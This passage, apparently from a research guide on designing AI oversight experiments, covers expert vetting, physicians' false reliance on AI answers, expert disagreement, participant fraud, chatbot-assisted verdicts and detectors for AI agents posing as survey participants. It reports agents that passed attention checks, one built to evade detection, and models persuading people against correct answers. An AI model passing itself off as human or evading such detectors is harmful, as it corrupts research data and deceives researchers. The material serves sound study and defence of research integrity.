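Expert contractor networks have sometimes failed to supply experts. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes "Bulba Experts", a programme the data company Scale AI used to provide training data for Google's AI systems. Its contributors were supposed to be authorities in their fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 they flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models, and many were paid for it.

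Genuine contractors may also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing this. In an oversight experiment, such a person could pass every identity and licence check but submit another model's judgments instead of their own.

People can also buy accounts that have already passed whatever checks a company makes. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Companies such as Outlier pay local rates, so a European account earns far more than one in a poorer country.

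These reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and they concern producing training data rather than oversight experiments. They are still a good reason not to accept a vendor's "expert" label as proof. Researchers should ask the vendor what it checked, repeat the most important checks themselves, and hold an unannounced video call with the experts partway through a long project. Asking them to explain a few of their verdicts on the call would also expose people who had not done the work.

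### How experts have performed as overseers

Genuine, careful experts can still be poor at catching an AI system's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could revise their own answers.

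The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published figures imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had accepted every answer it gave. The table, also calculated from these figures, divides the decisions by who was initially right.

| Physician's first answer | AI right | AI wrong |
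|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions, of which 467 ended right | 48 decisions, of which 31 ended right |
| Wrong | 171 decisions, of which 110 ended right | 44 decisions, of which none ended right |

The bottom right-hand cell is the most direct test of oversight, because prior knowledge could not help there. The physicians corrected none of the 44 errors. After seeing a wrong answer from the AI, they also abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers they had given. All the improvement came from adopting the AI's correct answers. The physicians are unlikely to have improved simply by thinking again, since a second look should have fixed at least a few errors when the AI was wrong.

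Sources made the physicians more trusting of the AI, whether or not it was right. When a physician had the right answer and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The samples are small, and the physicians could not question the AI or hear an opposing argument. Debate might help when a source seems to support a wrong answer, since an opponent could point out that it does not.

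Other medical trials have produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials comparing physicians who had AI help with physicians using conventional resources. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial, it improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but they took more time. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether the physician or the AI gave the first opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials.

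#### Experience and wrong advice

Experience partly protects people from bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with an AI suggestion. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

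The two groups were less than three points apart without the wrong suggestions and nearly 26 points apart with them. A qualification test that used only sound AI advice would have made these readers look almost equally good, so researchers choosing expert overseers should include some bad advice in the test.

The AI's mistakes must also require the relevant expertise to detect. Dong and colleagues planted 26 wrong scores in the AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked their experts how far they agreed with each assessment. When a randomly chosen planted error was compared with a randomly chosen correct score, the experts' ratings favoured the correct one about 77% of the time. However, the researchers had removed any error that could not be verified from the video alone, so the test was fair to participants from different fields but could not measure how much specialist knowledge helps.

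Experts are scarce, so many studies have each person work both with and without AI. Experts who see the same cases twice may remember them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists reviewed cases under both conditions in random order. The researchers repeated their analysis using only the first period, when nobody could have remembered a case. Researchers with enough material can instead give each expert different cases in the two conditions.

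### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

If experts often disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, and an answer key based on their opinions will contain errors. Their rate of agreement gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose two experts answer two-choice questions, each is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

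If they agree on 80% of questions, then

2*a*² − 2*a* + 1 = 0.80

*a* = (1 + √(2 × 0.80 − 1)) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.89

Each expert is therefore right about 89% of the time. (The equation's other solution, 11%, would describe experts who are nearly always wrong.) A judge who never made a mistake would score only about 89% against one expert's answer key, so that is the highest score a judge could expect.

Errors in the answer key also shrink the measured differences between formats, as careless participants do. Judges who are actually right 80% of the time in debate and 70% in consultancy will score about 73.2% and 65.5% against this key, if their errors are unrelated to the expert's.

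#### Why shared errors break the calculation

Experts often learn from the same textbooks, so the same trick questions may fool them. Suppose two experts make the same mistake on 20% of questions, and each also gets another 10% wrong that the other gets right. They agree on 80% of questions, but each is right on only 70%. If they made all the same mistakes, they would agree on every question, and a formula that estimates accuracy from agreement would put theirs at 100%.

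Disagreement between two experts limits how accurate they can be on average, whether or not their errors are independent. One of them is wrong on every two-choice question where they disagree, so if they disagree on 20% of these questions, they can't be right more than 90% of the time on average. High agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

The table applies the formula to agreement rates from three studies. The last column is only a rough guide, because these judgments are partly matters of opinion and the experts probably share some errors.

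| Judgment | Agreement between experts | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety proposals, before discussion (Baig and colleagues) | 53% | 62% |
| Reports of AI-run research (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 58% | 70% |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 71% | 82% |
| Safety proposals, final selection (Baig and colleagues) | 77% | 87% |

The GDPval figure gives half credit when only one grader declares a tie, so it fits the formula less well than the other figures do. An automated grader agreed with GDPval's human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

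#### Reducing disagreement

Baig and colleagues raised agreement among researchers by selecting which judgments to keep. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Discussion did not help overall: agreement with researchers from the other pair was 53% before it and 49% afterwards. But among judgments researchers were highly confident in, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The final benchmark used only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and agreement on those was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

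This selection makes the answer key more reliable but leaves out the close calls, where an overseer may need the most help. It also can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one was unaware of relevant earlier work. More time might have prevented some of these disagreements, since the schedule gave researchers about six minutes to read and score each proposal alone. But 44% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave or views of what makes research valuable. Better recruitment would not remove those, because capable researchers disagree on these questions.

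HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, provides much more data on disagreement. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries contributed to it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of these physicians about whether a model's reply met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders.

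The raw agreement makes the physicians' judgments look more consistent than they were. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who each marked 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time. Researchers should report this chance level alongside raw agreement whenever one answer is much more common than the other.

Replacing a few unusual graders would have reduced disagreement very little. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer questions may therefore improve an answer key more than stricter recruitment would, although missing context and ambiguous wording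 explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Using several experts per question also helps. If three experts are each right 89% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't correct errors that all three share, so it helps to choose experts who trained in different places and have them answer separately before any discussion.

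### Credentials or tested skill

Credentials don't guarantee correct answers. GPQA's experts had the right academic background and still got about a third of the questions wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench physicians disagreed no less when grading within their own specialty. This is only weak evidence against matching graders to cases by specialty, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each anonymous physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, and because they measured agreement rather than accuracy.

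A test measures skill directly, but only on the problems it contains. A person could pass ten questions on heart failure and still lack the experience to notice that an unusual patient needs different treatment. Someone could also pass with a chatbot's help. A credential represents years of varied practice that no short test can cover, and it is harder to get just to qualify for one study.

Tested skill should count for more than credentials when researchers choose people to set reference answers. A licence or degree is a sensible entry requirement, but researchers should keep the people who do best on secure problems and can explain their answers. Excluding someone who lacks the usual degree but consistently outperforms those who have it would make the answer key worse.

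For experts acting as overseers, the credential should decide who is eligible, because the law or an employer will often require it of real overseers. Researchers should still test these participants, but mainly to report their skill and to compare stronger overseers with weaker ones. If a study dropped the weakest third of its licensed doctors, it would overestimate how well hospitals could check their AI systems, unless the hospitals screened their doctors the same way.

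## Fraud, bots and answers written with AI

Checks on approval rates, skills and credentials rely on the person who passed them also giving the verdicts. Sometimes another person or a program gives the verdicts instead, and these two substitutions affect the results differently.

Some people falsely claim whatever country, age or occupation a study requires. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists warning signs from health surveys, including email addresses that follow one pattern, applicants who refuse to give professional details, and unusually many people who say they belong to underrepresented groups. Other people hold several accounts, or share or sell one. *Data Quality in Online Crowdsourced Surveys* describes US federal indictments over schemes that paid people to impersonate legitimate survey takers. In an oversight experiment, someone with three accounts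 gives three verdicts that the analysis treats as independent, and may already know the answer when giving the second.

*Scripted bots* are simple programs that fill in forms without understanding them. They answer roughly at random, so they pull accuracy towards 50%, as careless participants do. An *AI-assisted answer* comes from a real participant who used a chatbot. These answers, and those from autonomous agents, can raise accuracy, which makes them harder to notice.

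### People behind the "bots"

Researchers have often blamed bots for bad data that came from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed 97% of the responses in a Mechanical Turk sample to bots. The 2022 paper's authors had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as evidence of a bot, although people fail them too.

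*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (2026), by Jaffe, Moss, CloudResearch co-founder Leib Litman and colleagues, reports four studies spanning five years and concludes that most of the data problems came from fraudulent users outside the United States. In one test, the researchers showed pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. Among Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data, 96% gave the Indian names. The researchers also interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker IDs.

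The picture test is stronger evidence than the interviews, since a bot would not have shown up for an interview. CloudResearch benefits commercially from the conclusion that the solution is to vet people better. The studies also ended in 2023, before AI agents that can operate a browser were widely available. They are still good evidence that, at least in those years, a nonsensical answer usually came from a person. Someone who reads little English can't follow a debate and will probably guess, so this kind of fraud makes oversight look worse than it is.

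### How a private chatbot changes the results

A judge who consults a strong model no longer knows less than the system being judged. The expertise gap closes, and the study measures the private model instead of the judge. Suppose 10% of judges copy a model that is right 90% of the time, and the rest score 60%. The measured accuracy is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 60% = 63%

If a share *c* of judges copies answers from a model with accuracy *m*, and honest judges have accuracy *h*, cheating changes the judges' average accuracy by *c* × (*m* − *h*).

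If judges cheat equally often in debate and consultancy, the measured difference between the two shrinks slightly, but if they cheat more in one, a difference can appear where none exists. Suppose honest judges score 60% in both formats and cheating judges score 90%. If 15% of judges cheat in debate and 5% in consultancy, the measured scores are 64.5% and 61.5%. Judges might cheat more in debate if debates take longer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that people were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, though consulting ChatGPT may itself have lengthened some of them. Many oversight studies also pay a bonus for correct verdicts, which rewards judges for asking a better-informed model.

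Participants who copy an AI's answers can raise or lower the measured human score, depending on the questions. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 judged 90.4% of debates correctly, while people judged 57.6% correctly. If another 10% of those people had copied GPT-5.2's verdicts, the human score would have risen to about 61%. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where neither GPT-4 Turbo nor people could see the story, GPT-4 Turbo was the worse judge. If 10% of the contractors had copied its verdicts, their score would have fallen by about one percentage point in debate and two in consultancy.

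*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that cheating can inflate scores. In three Prolific studies that recorded keystrokes, participants whose answers appeared to come from elsewhere outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations would put the average cheater ahead of about 93% of honest participants.

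In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), 67% of suspected AI users answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Nearly all the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, and some had probably pasted in AI text for the written questions and clicked through the rest. Participants who use chatbots therefore inflate accuracy only if they ask the chatbot for the verdict, and careless ones may lower it.

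### How often participants use AI

Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they could see what people asked ChatGPT during a study. They linked the chat histories of 408 Prolific participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1.0% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time.

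About 5% of the group, 21 people, produced 64% of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help. The published figures imply that these 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their own submissions. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find a small set of participants who cheat every time.

The 1% could be too low, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories and 76.5% of the participants also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high, because the sample left out people who seldom use ChatGPT and the count included studies that allowed AI. The figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of them presumably short opinion surveys. An oversight experiment is usually longer and harder, so its rate may well be higher.

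Other studies have produced much higher estimates:

| Study | Participants | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific | ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1% of submissions, 68% of people at least once |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | 504 people on Prolific | People said they had ever used AI on a Prolific study | 11% of people |
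| Asher and colleagues | 928 people on Prolific | Pasted text, or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer | About 9% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific | Repeated copying and pasting, or an admission | 8% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on Mechanical Turk | The same | 83.7% of people |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 1% of submissions were classified as AI-assisted, but 68% of people counted as AI users, because each person made about 1,750 submissions on average and needed only one assisted submission to count. Some of the 68% may also have been misclassified, since each submission was another chance for an error.

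The rate of AI use also depends on the task. Asher and colleagues and Xu and Malkin measured it on written answers, where people are more likely to use AI than on a rating scale. Xu and Malkin's Prolific figure is based on only four people suspected of using AI, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. In a longer version of their survey, they suspected only one person in 50.

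In a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla, Werner and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported this as "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", a stronger claim than the pilot supports. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), describes the copying and pasting only as a sign of potential AI use. People often copy and paste for innocent reasons, such as looking up a word. Xu and Malkin found at least one instance of copying or pasting in 31% of their responses. In the Max Planck team's main study, which blocked pasting and added other protections, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

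Self-reports are a poor guide to how many participants use AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which about a third of Prolific users admitted to using AI on open-ended questions, three times the share in Sehgal and colleagues' survey. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to it, not even the five whose copying and pasting looked suspicious.

The very high Mechanical Turk figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. It was also an imperfect estimate of ordinary chatbot use, because about 41% of the participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or running several accounts.

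For a short study with written answers on a vetted platform, 1% to 9% is a reasonable planning range. Researchers can use it to test how much their conclusion depends on cheating, by rearranging the earlier formula:

honest accuracy = (measured accuracy − *c* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

If the measured accuracy is 63% and the model whose answers some judges copied is right 90% of the time, the honest judges scored between 60.3% and 62.7%. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, but an error of two or three points matters when a study finds that people with AI help score only slightly above or below the AI alone.

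### Agents that answer without a person

In 2025, Sean Westwood described an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Passing such checks is therefore no longer evidence that a person answered. Westwood called this a potentially existential threat to online surveys.

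Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed that an AI agent can complete a survey, but not that such agents are already widespread on the platforms. They say that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behaviour across studies. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else could test the agent. One of the five co-authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

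Gordon, the Prolific employee among them, also argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that cheating makes little economic sense, because surveys pay little, platforms limit each person to one account, and a cheat who gets caught loses the account and its earnings. This is plausible for a survey that pays a dollar but less convincing for an expert study that pays several hundred.

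In Prolific's own test, its detector caught all 125 runs by five AI agents and passed all 125 human participants (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). But with no errors among 125 people, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%. The participants also had the highest approval ratings on the platform, and 25 runs of one agent are less informative than one run each of 25 agents. CloudResearch has claimed similar accuracy for its own detector. Lin (2026) points out in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to beat them.

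The best independent evidence is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by Grace Zhang and colleagues. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed but commercial agents often failed. Prolific's failure rate of 6% was not significantly higher than the rate among the people tested in person. Some online failures may also have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. Together with the ten-platform comparison, which found few agents outside Mechanical Turk, these results suggest that agents are still rare on the better platforms.

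Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests caught all the agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught the one agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, but that agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, warn that cost may not deter fraud for long, because AI agents are quickly getting cheaper. At $6.23 per run, an agent would lose money on the $4.50 detective-story session, but it would already make money on the $17.50 that Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers for each question.

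### What each defence catches

No single defence covers every threat, and several of the most popular ones work poorly when the judge's main answer is a click.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | People who did not know the rule, and some commercial AI agents | People who intend to cheat |
| Identity checks | Duplicate accounts and false ages or locations | A verified person who asks a chatbot or passes the work to someone else |
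| Keystroke and paste records | Written answers that a participant pasted in | A verdict that a participant clicked after asking a chatbot |
| Platform authenticity checks | Pasted text and automated browsing, using separate checks | A person who gets a chatbot's help with a multiple-choice verdict |
| Screen recording | Chatbots and searches on the recorded screen | Help from a second device |
| Live sessions | Impersonation and most outside help | Very little, but the cost rules them out for most large studies |

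Telling participants not to use AI costs nothing and probably helps. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number they suspected of using it fell from four to none, though a drop that small could be chance. The page with this request also affected AI agents. Anthropic's Claude agent refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30.

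The instructions for an oversight experiment need more careful wording than "do not use AI", because participants are there to talk to an AI. "Use only the assistant on this page" is clearer. If the study allows web searches, the instructions should also cover the AI-written summaries in search results.

Identity checks are the main defence against duplicate accounts and false locations, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby argue that stricter checks using biometrics would drive away people with reasons to avoid a registry, such as undocumented workers and political minorities. Losing them would matter most in studies that need judges who resemble the public.

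#### Why clicked verdicts are hard to protect

Paste records can reveal chatbot use because most people who use a chatbot to write an answer paste its text into the form. A judge in a debate can show the arguments to a chatbot and click the answer it recommends without pasting anything into the form. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% included help with a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer. Prolific's check for chatbot use covers only free text. Its check for AI agents covers every type of question but detects automated behaviour, so it would miss a person who clicks the verdict themselves.

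Asking judges to explain their verdicts gives these tools text to examine. This will expose some cheats, but not anyone who takes the verdict from a chatbot and writes the explanation unaided. Software for detecting AI writing is unlikely to catch them either, since *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that such software was designed for long texts, not short survey answers.

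Researchers can also record how often a participant leaves the study's browser tab, but this is weak evidence of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's data, a rule based on tab switches agreed with their main method for 79.9% of participants, but a rule that classified nobody as an AI user would have agreed for 77%. Completion times were no better, as the suspected AI users, if anything, took longer than the others.

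When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. More conscientious participants might respond better.

#### Recording and supervising judges

A screen recording shows how a judge reached a verdict, including any use of a chatbot on that screen. Xu and Malkin regard it as a last resort because it invades privacy. It seems easier to justify for well-paid contractors who agree to it in advance, as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did, than for crowd-platform workers in a 15-minute study.

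Rilla and colleagues consider live video sessions the most secure option, but supervising 400 judges for 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. Researchers could supervise a random subset and compare its accuracy with everyone else's. This would reveal only severe cheating, because detecting that cheating had raised accuracy from 60% to 63% would take about 4,000 verdicts in each group.

It may be cheaper to choose questions that a private chatbot can't help much with. The bias is *c* × (*m* − *h*), so it is zero when the chatbot is as accurate as an honest judge, however many people cheat. Researchers can measure *m* by giving popular chatbots exactly what the judges will see. Hidden stories suit this approach, provided that the chatbot can't find the text online. Specialist questions don't suit it, because they create an expertise gap only if the model knows more than the judge.

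### When a flag is probably wrong

A detector's accuracy says little about an individual flag unless the researcher also knows how common cheating is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of cheats (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 2% of honest people (its *false-positive rate*). Among 1,000 judges, 1% of whom cheat, it will catch about 9.5 of the 10 cheats and flag about 19.8 of the 990 honest judges. The share of flags that are right is

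9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 32%

If 15% of 1,000 judges cheat, the detector will catch 142.5 of the 150 cheats and wrongly flag 17 honest judges, so about 89% of its flags will be right. A flag from the same detector is therefore convincing on a platform with many cheats but more likely wrong than right on one with few.

Gordon reports that Prolific's chatbot check has a precision (the share of flags that were right) of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If both figures come from the same test, at least about 30% of the answers in it must have been AI-assisted. In a study where only 1% of answers are AI-assisted, the same false-positive rate would mean a precision of at most 63%, even if the check caught all of them.

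Some tests are much worse. Gordon found that a set of visual puzzles caught every AI agent but also flagged 29% of the human participants. If 1% of a sample were AI agents, only about 3% of those flagged would be AI agents.

Requiring a second sign of cheating makes false accusations much less likely. If two detectors like the one in the first example make unrelated errors, about 96% of the people flagged by both will be cheats, even if only 1% of participants cheat. In practice the errors will often be related. For example, an honest participant who writes answers in a separate document and pastes them in will trigger both a paste detector and a count of tab switches. An admission or a screen recording is better confirmation than another measure of browser behaviour.

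### Excluding data without punishing honest people

Researchers need stronger evidence to refuse payment for a verdict than to drop it from the analysis. Losing 2% of honest judges at random does a study very little harm, so researchers can exclude data on fairly weak evidence if they fix the rule beforehand and report the results with and without the exclusions. But a wrongful rejection denies an honest person their pay and damages their approval record.

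The mock-jury study rejected nine of 212 people, some of whom may have been honest. A false-positive rate of 0.6% would mean that about one of the nine was honest, and a rate of 2% would mean that about four were.

The same people may also be wrongly flagged repeatedly. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific advises against using its agent check in studies that require assistive technology, because the check may falsely flag participants. Someone who chooses to use such technology could be falsely flagged in any study that uses the check. Excluding these people would be unfair and would bias the sample, so researchers should ask about assistive technology and let participants explain a flag before deciding whether to exclude them.

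The guarantee protects researchers less than its name suggests. Prolific refunds double the cost of submissions that its own check flags as coming from an agent, but it accepts no other evidence, so researchers get nothing for agents that the check misses.

Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected of cheating. That policy is safer when the only evidence is a detector's flag, but it does nothing to discourage cheating. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers had approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. Most of those researchers probably never noticed the AI use.

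Platforms are better placed to act because they can combine weak evidence from many studies. With the example detector, an honest person would collect about two flags in 100 studies, while one of the 21 heaviest ChatGPT users would collect about seven. After 500 studies, the totals would be about 10 and 36, making the two easy to tell apart. This calculation assumes that honest people are flagged at random. A screen reader could cause repeated false flags, so a platform would still have to check whether someone with 36 flags was using a chatbot.

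## Qualification tests and trial tasks

An honest participant whose identity has been verified can still be a poor judge. Researchers can screen for this with a *qualification test*, which people must pass to enter the study. The test is worth using only if people who do well on it also judge well later.

A general reasoning test uses arithmetic or logic problems unrelated to the study's subject and should predict how well someone weighs unfamiliar arguments. A knowledge test should predict how many of the study's questions a person could answer without help, and researchers use it to exclude high scorers. A trial task is a short version of the experiment's main task and should predict accuracy in the experiment.

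Researchers can check these predictions in a pilot that admits everyone regardless of score, because if they admit only those who pass, they can't find out how the others would have judged. For reasoning tests and trial tasks, they would compare scores with later accuracy on new questions. For knowledge tests, they would use the verdicts people give before seeing any arguments. The pilot needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 350 for a correlation of 0.15.

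A knowledge test meant to exclude people who know the subject has an extra weakness, because they can fail it on purpose. Researchers should therefore pay everyone the same for taking the test and not reveal that a low score gets people into the study.

### Do reasoning tests predict good judging?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Prolific by Recchia and colleagues, in which 192 people questioned a language model about law, medicine and Lojban and then took four reasoning tests.

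| Test | Example of a problem | Correlation with judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | If one ticket in 1,000 wins a car, what percentage of tickets win? | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | All animals have hairs, and carpets have hairs. Does it follow that carpets are animals? | 0.15 |
| Cognitive reflection | How much dirt is there in a hole of a given size? | Not significant |
| Lolo puzzle | In what order should a character push blocks around a grid to reach a chest safely? | Not significant |

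Numeracy scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of 0.25), and syllogism scores for about 2% (a correlation of 0.15). The syllogism result could easily be chance, since it was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and the researchers tried four tests. When they added the numeracy, cognitive reflection and syllogism scores to fuller statistical models, none of the three predicted accuracy. Some of these models included answers from before the conversation, which were mostly guesses and may have hidden a weak relationship.

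The experiment could not have found a strong correlation, because each person judged only four questions. Suppose people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points around the average of 71%. Luck would then account for most of the differences in their scores, and even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with those scores at only about 0.41. With 48 questions each, the maximum would be about 0.84. Numeracy may therefore be more closely related to true accuracy than the observed correlation of 0.25. That correlation may also partly reflect effort, since someone who rushed through the whole session would do badly on both the numeracy test and the judging.

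Skill may also matter less once judges see an AI's answer. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, ten freelancers worked with web search but no AI. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 varied no more than expected by chance. Perhaps seeing the model's answers brought the scores of both strong and weak judges closer to the model's own accuracy of 75%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but a test of unaided skill may not identify people who would overrule a model.

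Resistance to persuasion may need its own test, because a knowledge test doesn't measure it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. In one experiment, a language model argued against the correct answer that each person had been most confident about. Average confidence in those answers was 95%, yet the model changed people's minds in 42% of conversations.

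Jones and colleagues found that people high in *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were best at resisting persuasion. This trait seems worth measuring, but someone who resists every adviser will also reject good advice. The trait may also fail to identify people who avoid relying on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that need for cognition did not predict how often people used AI on a task, but a favourable attitude to AI did.

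Researchers could also grade the reasons people give for their verdicts. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues found that judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although the stories differed in difficulty. No style of reasoning protected judges from the biases the debaters exploited. Grading reasons may therefore help identify accurate judges, but not judges who resist manipulation.

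### Designing a trial task

A trial task can test both judging and resistance to persuasion, as long as some of the advice is wrong. It should also cover every format in the study, because a trial with only debates would favour people who are good at judging debates. Khan and colleagues split their 24 trial questions equally among live and fixed versions of debate and consultancy.

Telling candidates the right answers can change how they judge later. When Jones and colleagues gave feedback after each conversation, an adviser with a perfect record won people over 67% of the time in the final conversation, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. If a trial includes feedback and an unusually reliable adviser, judges could learn to trust the advisers in the main study too much. Researchers can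 avoid this by withholding the answers or making the trial adviser right as often as those in the main study.

If no answer key exists, researchers can screen candidates by how much they agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues did. Ranking candidates by agreement gave similar results to ranking them by accuracy, but both rankings used the same trial questions, so the similarity does not show that the trial predicted later accuracy. The nine people they dropped did not judge in the main experiment, so their accuracy there is unknown.

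Agreement can also be a poor guide to correctness. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates of at least 99%. The workers first rated summaries of three documents, and the researchers checked these ratings against their own. The 26 workers who made few or no mistakes then had to complete ten longer tasks, and 12 did. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed.

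On a later task, the eight selected workers who finished had an agreement score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for unselected workers. But the correlation between their ratings and those of experts was only 0.03, and the sample was so small that the true correlation could have been anywhere from −0.61 to 0.65. Selection clearly produced workers who agreed with one another, but Zhang and colleagues could not show that the workers' ratings were accurate.

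The trial task should include some questions with known answers. Promptness and cooperativeness can also matter, and Recchia and colleagues chose their freelancers partly for these qualities.

### How AI laboratories have screened labellers

AI companies face a similar problem when they hire *labellers*, the people whose ratings help to train a model. The best-known example is OpenAI's screening of labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI compared applicants' judgments with those of its researchers and graded the applicants' written replies to sensitive prompts. It looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of six out of seven, but treated both as soft cut-offs. It hired about 40 contractors.

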